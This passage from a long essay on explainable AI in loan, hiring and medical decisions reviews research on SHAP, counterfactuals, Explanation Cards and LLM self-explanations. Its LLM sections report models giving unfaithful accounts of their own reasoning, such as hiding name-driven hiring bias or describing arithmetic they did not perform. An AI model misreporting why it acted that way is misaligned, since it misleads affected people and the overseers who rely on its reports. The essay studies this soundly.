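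Readers of SHAP charts may also wrongly assume that an input with a large share must be related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) summarises proofs that SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can all give weight to inputs with no statistical link to the outcome the model predicts. Suppose the income on file includes one-off bonuses, which have nothing to do with whether people repay. A good model would subtract the bonus from the income, so the bonus would get its own share. The explanation would describe the model correctly, but a reader could easily conclude that people with bonuses are bad borrowers.

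### When methods disagree

The four explanations of the loan refusal seemed to conflict because they addressed different questions. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that data scientists often encounter such conflicts in their work. They interviewed 25 American data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy favoured refusing a loan and another in which the same bankruptcy favoured approving it.

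The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several models. One was a neural network trained to reproduce the COMPAS risk category of 4,937 defendants from seven facts about each. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs, the two methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods tended to disagree more on a credit dataset with 20 facts per person, and the conflicts were at least as severe for neural networks as for simpler models.

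In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations from the COMPAS network and said which one they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement and SHAP was an option, they chose it about two-thirds of the time. Some cited a method's theory or how recent it was, and others picked the explanation that matched their intuition about what should matter. Intuition is a poor guide here because an explanation can look right without being faithful to the model. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

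Such conflicts don't prove any of the methods wrong. They become a problem when an applicant gets a single list of "the most important factors" without being told which question it answers, or that another method would have produced a different list.

### When the bank and the applicant want different things

In high-risk decisions, the organisation whose decision is in question usually chooses the explanation method. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations from adversarial ones. A firm that builds a system for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want it to work, so the firm has good reason to give helpful explanations. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to accuse it of discrimination, so it would prefer an explanation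 that gives her no grounds for complaint.

The bank can hide an unfair rule without lying. Suppose its rule about years in the job disadvantages parents who took time off. It can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of €42,000, and never mention the eight years. It can also choose the group that SHAP compares her with, which changes the shares. Organisations can go further and manipulate explanations so that a discriminatory model looks harmless.

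Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are pointless or even harmful in adversarial situations. An outside examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. If she can query the model herself, she would do better to test its decisions directly. They think a society unwilling to give organisations this much discretion has to forbid black boxes for those decisions and require interpretable models.

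This goes a little too far, because banks and applicants don't disagree about everything. A bank loses money when it turns away people who would have repaid. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which came three years after the paper, also requires an account of what the organisation actually did with the person's data, which makes it riskier to leave out the years in the job. But the ruling doesn't specify which method to use or whom to compare the applicant with, so a bank can still choose among several truthful explanations.

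### Debugging and Explanation Cards

Post-hoc methods are more useful to the people who build models. If SHAP attributes a large share of a prediction to a patient's hospital number, a developer can remove the number, retrain the model and check how its predictions change. A false alarm wastes an afternoon. She doesn't have to trust the explanation, because she has the model and can test the explanation against it.

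Even harsh critics accept this use. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by about 50 researchers, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) consider the tools helpful for debugging but think the field made a mistake by trying to explain black boxes to users. They would rather have experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results. But like other testing, this wouldn't tell a refused applicant whether the bank had made a mistake in her case.

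Another option is to keep the explanations and add the facts that they lack. In October 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed Explanation Cards, which say how far an explanation holds and what the reader may conclude from it. Their example for loans comes from a decision tree trained on old German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks. The card tells the applicant four things:

- The system refused her because she has no savings, and she should save 100 marks before she applies again.
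- This advice stays valid if she saves more than that, but not if she opens a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other facts, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her, may alter the decision.
- The system also refuses similar applicants who are under 26.5 years old and have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, and it gives them the same advice.

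The warning about the checking account is the best argument for the card. Few people would guess that opening an account could keep them from getting a loan, and an ordinary counterfactual wouldn't include that warning.

The group proved that a counterfactual becomes informative if it comes with a region in which it stays valid, or a region of similar people to whom the same advice applies. Without either region, it remains uninformative, even if the applicant knows that saving more than the suggested amount won't hurt her.

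In our example, the first bank could tell the applicant on its card that an income of €42,000 would be enough, that earning more or staying longer in her job wouldn't change this, and that she would need €50,000 if she missed another payment. To be honest with her, the second bank would have to warn that this advice fails if she also clears the missed payment and stays in her job for more than five years, and she would see at once that something was wrong with the model.

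Cards for SHAP are harder to read. In the group's example, a doctor uses a system that predicts heart disease in a 43-year-old patient. The card plots the SHAP values for age of the 50 most similar patients, with a band showing how much the prediction changes when only age changes. The band is necessary because the plot can mislead. In one example, the SHAP values rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls, because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. If the band is wide, the doctor knows not to draw conclusions from the plot.

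A card can't fix every explanation. The region in which a counterfactual holds may be so small that no applicant could land in it, though the card would at least show this. The group hasn't yet tested whether cards prevent misunderstandings. The bank also writes its own card, so the conflict of interest remains. However, a card contains definite claims about how the model treats other people, which a regulator with access to the model can check, while an explanation like "Income: −4" gives the regulator much less to check.

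### Ranking methods against the AI Act

A bank that has to explain decisions under the EU AI Act may simply want to know which method to use. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, a study from April, compared ten of them. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, and weighted the ratings by how strongly they thought each article of the Act requires the property. A score of 1 is the maximum:

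| Part of the AI Act | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations for affected people (Article 86) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Information for deployers and human oversight (Articles 13–14) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to find if-then rules that imitate the model. A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one input.

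The scores look more precise than they are. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised all of them after reading the literature. Anchors came second for Article 86 largely because they got full marks for brevity. They scored only 1 out of 5 for stability, since running the method twice can produce different rules.

Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP 5 out of 5 for including every input that matters and leaving out those that don't. But Bilodeau and colleagues showed that an input can have a SHAP value of zero even though changing it would change the output. Sovrano and colleagues say their ratings only compare the ten methods with one another, and that a high score doesn't prove compliance. SHAP may well be the best of the ten, but a bank that relies on it alone can't tell its applicant whether a higher income would help her.

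## Can the decisions of a large language model be explained?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely every possible token is to come next. Employers use LLMs to screen job applicants, and the same models can assess loan files or patients' notes. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) mentions similar systems at LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles.

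Anyone can ask an LLM for the reasons behind its output. The answer, called a self-explanation, would be much easier for an applicant to read than a SHAP chart, but it can be clear and convincing without being faithful.

### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

Suppose the bank gives our applicant's file to an LLM and asks for a decision, followed by a reason. The model writes "refused" and then "because of the missed payment". The written reason can't have caused the decision, because it came afterwards. The model has learned from many human explanations what people tend to write after a refusal, and nothing forces the reason it writes to match what caused the decision.

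Many systems write out their reasoning before deciding. This text, called a chain of thought, can affect the decision because the model reads it before answering. But the model also reads the applicant's file, and the name in it can influence both the decision and the arguments for it.

LLMs can also argue for decisions they didn't make. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models decisions about job applicants, patients, borrowers and defendants, and asked them to explain those decisions. Veldanda then asked each model to justify the opposite decision on the same facts. The models responded in 396 of 400 cases, and the other four were technical errors.

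To test whether a self-explanation is faithful, researchers alter one factor, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentioned that factor. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier research on GPT-3.5. Asked to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, the model chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations usually cited skills and often age, but never gender.

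The trials have to be repeated because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that an ordinary counterfactual makes little sense here, since running the same prompt again might reverse the outcome. They instead look for changes to the prompt that alter the *probability* of an outcome. Measuring probabilities also reveals factors that matter without being decisive, such as the missed payment in the bank's formula, which a test for reversals alone would miss.

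### Does a stated reason for rejection do any work?

If an LLM says it rejected someone for lacking something, you can add what was missing and ask again. Rastogi (2026) tried this on six open models, which anyone can download and run, in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile, not job applicants.

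Llama-3.1-8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, giving as its reason that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a false sentence to that profile, saying that the director had died in 2010. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. It didn't switch when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, or put either sentence in the profile of an option the model hadn't mentioned.

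Most cases were less clear. The table counts the cases in which only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the option it had rejected:

| Test | Cases compared | Only the missing fact worked | Only the irrelevant sentence worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | about 380 | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options | about 310 | 10 | 6 |
| First three models, six options | about 550 | 32 | 15 |

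The missing fact did better in all three tests, but only the first result was still significant after Rastogi corrected for having run twelve comparisons. In that test, the fact made the difference in just 25 of about 380 cases. The relevant sentences also read more smoothly, so the models may have reacted to how natural they sounded. The effect was weaker among the pairs that were closest in how natural they sounded.

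The most statistically secure result was unrelated to the model's stated reasons. In the six-option test, an irrelevant sentence drew the model to an option more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option's profile than when it was added to the profile of an option the model hadn't mentioned, by 36 cases to 9. The rejected option is usually the runner-up, so almost any change to its profile may be enough to change the choice. A researcher who had tested only the missing fact could easily have mistaken this effect for evidence that the stated reason mattered.

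In about 32% of the specific rejections in a pilot study, the model said a fact was missing when the profile contained it. A rejected job applicant could catch a mistake like this by comparing the explanation with her CV. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original choices. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

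### Explanations that help predict decisions

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from much stronger models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether a model's reasoning was faithful. Earlier tests often put a misleading hint in the prompt and checked whether the model reported using it. Newer models are misled by such hints less often, so these tests are becoming less informative.

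Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from real data on topics such as heart disease, diabetes, income and employees leaving their jobs, and the two cases in each of these pairs differed in at most two facts.

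Five other LLMs acted as observers. Each saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain would be 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or a third. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and every model's explanations helped on average. Günther and colleagues' test of informativeness counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty, while this test also counts improvements in the observers' guesses.

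But the observers still got about nine-tenths of the gain when the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference was consistent across all five model families, so models do seem to have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack. Most of the gain, though, probably comes from LLMs having similar ideas about what causes heart disease or makes people leave their jobs.

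Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Explanations of such dilemmas gave a gain of only 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes.

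### Hiring bias that the reasons don't mention

For a rejected candidate, the quality of the average explanation matters less than whether her own hides something, such as the influence of her race. Karvonen and Marks looked for such cases by giving LLMs real CVs from IT workers, changing the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asking whether to invite the candidate to an interview.

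The models showed almost no bias when a short, simple prompt told them not to discriminate. Adding realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, led them to favour Black over white candidates and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Neither keyword searches nor a second LLM found any mention of race or gender in the models' reasoning.

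The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the name, and the model's reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender in any of them. The gap is too large and one-sided to come from close decisions that any small change would have reversed, though a few of the 63 may have been that close. Someone rejected in one of these cases might read that he lacked leadership experience, which could be true even though a different name would have got him the interview.

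A much larger study found bias in the same direction. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models choose between pairs of invented candidates for 177 occupations, with 70,800 choices per model. The CVs stated each candidate's gender, race and disability. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men, an advantage about as large as that from an extra year of education. They selected Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

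In the experiments on human employers that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, equally qualified Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer. The LLMs were less biased against disabled people than human employers were, and they favored Black applicants.

Ten of the instruction-following models had a "pre-trained" version, which had only learned to continue text. Comparing the versions showed that the later training, known as alignment, made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. The pre-trained versions barely responded to qualifications either, so part of this increase may come from the models learning to use the information in CVs at all. Since the models answered only "1" or "2", the study can't show whether they would have revealed the bias if asked for their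 reasons.

Checking a model's reasoning for bias isn't a reliable substitute for checking its decisions. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in their reasoning was only loosely related to bias in their answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6.

Explanations may also be worse for some groups than for others. Veldanda compared explanations that differed only in details such as the person's name, and reported significant differences on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty. But the main analysis ignores which group got the longer or friendlier text. Any two names are also likely to produce slightly different wording, and Veldanda didn't measure how much by comparing names from the same group. An analysis that did consider direction found only four significant differences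 out of 25, when about one would be expected by chance. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men, and explanations for Muslims gave fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians. The result for Muslims used only 40 pairs, so it is weak evidence but worth investigating further.

The negative findings about hiring don't contradict Mayne and colleagues. A gain in prediction is an average over many facts, mostly ordinary ones such as chest pain or commuting distance. A model could explain these fairly well and still never mention a racial bias that changes one decision in ten. Mayne and colleagues found no sign that changes in race or sex made explanations of income predictions more misleading than usual, so explanations may not always omit such influences. But an applicant can't tell whether her explanation is one of the misleading ones. Mayne and colleagues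 also warn that an average may not be enough where safety is critical.

### Making the decision fit the explanation

Luo and colleagues try to solve the problem from the other end. Instead of making the model confess that gender mattered, they prevent gender from mattering. Their method has four steps:

1. A second LLM lists the facts in the question, such as each candidate's age, gender and skills.
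2. The first LLM answers and explains its answer, and the second notes which facts the explanation credits.
3. The second LLM deletes all the other facts from the question.
4. The first LLM answers the shortened question without seeing the original, and this answer counts.

In the nursing example, gender is never given as a reason in the explanation, so the final decision is made without using gender. The method doesn't require access to the model's internal workings, so a deployer could use it with a model rented from another company.

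To evaluate the method, the researchers measured the correlation between each fact's real effect on the answers and how often the explanations credited it. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. On quiz questions with planted hints, the method raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. It did less well on 100 questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a woman in a wheelchair or a blonde woman knew the material she was presenting. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma but hardly changed for Qwen3.5-9B, and the margins of error overlapped for all three models tested. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the explanations left out 6 influential facts, down from 12.

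The method removes only what the second LLM identifies as a separate fact. Deleting "woman" from a CV won't help much if the CV still mentions a women's football team. The method can also delete facts that should count. If the bank's LLM didn't mention the applicant's three years in her job, the final decision would ignore them. And the method doesn't prevent explanations from citing facts that have no effect on the answer.

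### Tracing a decision inside the network

A more direct approach is to examine the calculations that produced the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using millions of *features*. Each feature is a pattern of activity that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as pregnancy or the state of Texas. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the next token, and drew the most important links as a graph. Then they suppressed some features in the original model to check whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

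In one example, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked Claude which other symptom a doctor should check for, and it suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the features for her pregnancy and symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that the researchers hadn't mentioned in the prompt. These activated features for other signs of pre-eclampsia, including visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude suggested decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

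A doctor could use an explanation like this, and the experiment gives her evidence for it that no self-explanation could. In the same research, Claude gave an unfaithful explanation of its own arithmetic. It added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum on one path and working out the last digit on another. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

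But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs covered only a small part of what the model did. Anthropic said at the time that understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. A CV and a job advertisement can easily run to a thousand words, and an employer may have hundreds of applicants.

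That quarter was measured on a small model from 2024 and may not hold for the much larger models of late 2026. Goethals and colleagues still say that the internal workings of LLMs are largely inscrutable, even to their developers. They add that methods for examining them require deep expertise, are hard to transfer from one type of model to another, and may not produce anything that the people concerned can understand. The hiring research from 2026 measures the influence of one concept at a time, rather than tracing whole decisions, in open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. An employer that rents a closed model can't do even this, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

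AI researchers expected slow progress. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 912 of them whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% thought the chances were better than even (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

### Removing bias from the inside

You can change what influences a decision without tracing all of it. After finding that the models' reasoning didn't reveal their hiring bias, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the bias directly from four open models. As an LLM processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. They averaged these numbers separately for texts about Black people and texts about white people, then subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, the result is a direction that tracks race. They found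 a direction for gender in the same way.

While a model read a CV, they replaced each list of numbers v with

v − (v · u − b) × u

Here u is the direction for race, v · u measures how far v lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every candidate to the midpoint and leaves the rest of v unchanged. The researchers applied it to race and gender, at every token in every layer.

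The remaining bias was always below 2.5 percentage points and typically below one. The edit also worked when the CVs contained no names but mentioned a college where most students are Black, such as Morehouse. Deleting names wouldn't have prevented bias based on the college. The edit lowered three of the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about one percentage point or less, and the fourth's by 3.7.

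This is good evidence that race and gender influenced the decisions, because removing them from the model's internal representation removed most of the gap. But it doesn't explain any individual decision. A rejected candidate would know that her race probably hadn't affected the decision, but she still wouldn't know why she was rejected.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside some of their models. In Olmo-3-32B, alignment had shifted the internal effect of a candidate being female or Black towards being hired, and the effect of being disabled slightly away from it in the final layers. This matches the models' choices. It may be partly because the alignment data contained less material advocating equality for disabled people than for women or racial minorities.

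Internal measurements can be hard to interpret. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that represents how expert a person seems. They subtracted the model's average activity on sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from its average on sentences by self-described experts. Strengthening this direction in Gemma-2-2B raised the share of IT applicants the model would hire from 50% to 75%, and weakening it lowered the share to 25%.

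The researchers also argue that models can have hidden biases about expertise even when hiring rates do not differ between groups, as was the case here. Their evidence is weaker. In their main comparison, which used career questions rather than CVs, they report no significant differences by gender or race. In Llama-3-8B, the applicants the model rejected often scored *higher* for expertise than those it accepted. The researchers named the direction "expertise", but the model may not use it for exactly that. An auditor who relied on the name alone could reach the wrong conclusion about why someone was rejected.

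### What should LLMs do in high-risk decisions?

The evidence doesn't support letting an LLM make a decision and sending the affected person its stated reasons as the explanation. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling entitles that person to know the procedure and principles "actually applied", and nobody at the bank could confirm that the stated reasons had anything to do with either. A loan officer who reads the reasons before approving a decision has the same problem. She can check a stated reason, such as a missing payslip, against the file, but she can't see what the LLM left out.

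A deployer that uses an LLM anyway can at least test it by changing facts in the application and running it many times. It might then be able to tell an applicant that the model refused her in 90 of 100 runs, and in only 40 of 100 without the missed payment. This would accurately describe the model's behaviour, but it would also reveal that the decision was partly luck, which many applicants would reasonably consider grounds for complaint. Testing with different names is more useful for finding discrimination than reading the model's reasoning, as long as the test prompts are as detailed as the real ones. If the model is open, the deployer can also edit race and gender out of it and repeat the tests.

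A safer option is to let the LLM find facts and leave the decision to a simple scoring formula. The bank's LLM could read the applicant's payslips, credit report and employment contract, and enter the three numbers that the formula uses. Nobody would know exactly how the LLM had found the numbers, but this wouldn't matter because the applicant could compare them with her own documents. If the LLM had counted a payment twice, she could point to the line in the credit report and the bank could recalculate her score.

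This works only if people can check the facts. If the LLM rated the applicant's "reliability" from 1 to 10 instead, the formula would have an opaque input. The bank should also link each number to the passage it came from, hide names from the LLM where possible, and test whether the LLM makes more mistakes with some groups' documents than with others'.

None of the studies above compared this arrangement with an LLM that decides by itself, so it is unclear how much less accurate it would be. The formula would also still have no input for a good excuse, such as being in hospital when a payment was due. If the applicant's file contained a letter about this, the LLM could flag it for a loan officer who could overrule the score and would have to record her reasons.

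## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A loan officer who can overrule the bank's system is a useful safeguard only if she notices when the system is wrong. In most experiments, people who saw explanations caught few extra mistakes, and sometimes they caught fewer than people without explanations, even though odd reasons in an explanation ought to make a person suspicious.

### Measuring the benefit

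Suppose the officer would decide 70 out of 100 applications correctly by herself, and the system would decide 80 correctly. With the system's recommendations, she gets 77 right. Researchers call it augmentation when a person does better with AI than without it, and synergy when the two together do better than either alone. This example shows augmentation but not synergy, so the bank would make fewer mistakes if it let the system decide.

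The total number of correct decisions can hide how people use the advice. Suppose the officer overrules 8 of the system's 80 correct recommendations (underreliance) and follows 15 of its 20 wrong ones (overreliance), so she gets 77 decisions right. Then the bank adds explanations, which make her trust the system more. Now she overrules only 3 correct recommendations but follows all 20 wrong ones. She still gets 77 right, but she no longer catches any of the system's mistakes.

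If a system is usually right, people can become more accurate just by following it more often, even if its explanations are worthless. A study therefore has to include wrong advice to show whether explanations help people catch mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so it can't show whether they do.

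### Seeing the whole formula

The bank's formula is its own complete explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested whether seeing a formula like this helps people spot bad results. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like the bank's, was a weighted sum. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

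People who could see the weights of a two-input model were better at guessing its predictions than people who couldn't. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. The model greatly overvalued one invented apartment with three bathrooms and only one bedroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

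The researchers themselves had used the weights to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. This is a good reason to show a readable model to auditors, who have time to look for its weaknesses, even if seeing the weights doesn't help someone who has to judge one case after another.

### Doctors and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 American clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models gave patients aged 80 or older a high chance of pneumonia, according to a university article by Malcom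 and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Half the clinicians also got heatmaps as explanations, showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
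| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and this could easily have been chance. The margin of error allows for a recovery of up to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless. Still, some of them highlighted irrelevant things such as low bone density, and clinicians mostly failed to draw the right conclusion, which required realising that the model was using the bones as a sign of age and that age alone shouldn't settle the diagnosis.

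Heatmaps have also added little in tests with more specialised doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps, but the increase from adding heatmaps wasn't statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

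### When the person and the AI are equally good

In many early studies, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that they could hardly have improved on its decisions. For a fairer test, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test.

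On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, they were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI didn't improve on this, with people right 88% of the time. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to see.

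People's opinions of the help they got were a poor guide to its value. For the beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful when it came with phrases a researcher had highlighted in the review, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, even though the highlights hadn't made them significantly more accurate.

### What the meta-analyses show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, or roughly 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

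Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. The first two tasks in this table come from one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, and the beer reviews come from Bansal and colleagues.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |

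People can barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, so they probably can't tell when an AI has misjudged a review, whereas people who know birds well can tell when an AI has misidentified a bird.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an analysis of 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, such as large language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found and analysed the papers. The overall pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

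The result for explanations did change, with people gaining significantly more from working with the AI when it gave explanations. Language models may give more helpful explanations than earlier systems did. A heatmap can only show a doctor where to look, while a language model can remind her of a drug interaction, which she can then look up.

But this doesn't show that explanations help people catch mistakes. The gain is relative to people working alone, and it could arise if explanations persuaded people to follow an AI that outperformed them more often. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways from those without.

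### Why people miss the mistakes

People often take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are more likely to agree with a claim when someone explains it, even if the explanation is wrong. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns of an "illusion of understanding", in which people think they have grasped the logic of a model that is too complex for them.

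Reading an explanation also takes attention away from the case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that their participants were so busy with the weights that they overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. Similarly, an officer adding up points might not notice that a 22-year-old applicant has supposedly been in her job for 15 years.

Even an officer who reads carefully may have nothing to compare the explanation with. "Missed payments: −4" looks the same whether the applicant missed a payment or the bank recorded someone else's under the applicant's name. The officer has to check the payment records to find out which happened. An explanation is therefore most likely to help if it directs the officer to a fact that can be checked quickly, such as the date of the missed payment.

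### Remedies

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants price every apartment before introducing the model. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes. The extra step probably made participants look at each apartment more carefully, but a bank that did this would have to pay its officers to consider every application twice.

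In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Such warnings are easy to add once a system can detect unusual cases, but they don't help with a wrong recommendation about an applicant who looks ordinary.

Bansal and colleagues showed people evidence for both sides, highlighting the most negative words in a review as well as the most positive. In a pilot study, this reduced overreliance compared with explaining only the AI's answer, but it didn't make people more accurate overall, and participants tended to find it less useful. They then showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but still weren't significantly more accurate. Someone who doubts the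 AI's answer still has to find the right one, and with this method people get no warning when the AI is confident and wrong.

Showing how confident the AI is worked as well as any of these explanations and takes a second to read. But the confidence score has to be reliable. The AI that judged the reviews estimated its own accuracy poorly, so the researchers had to correct its scores first.

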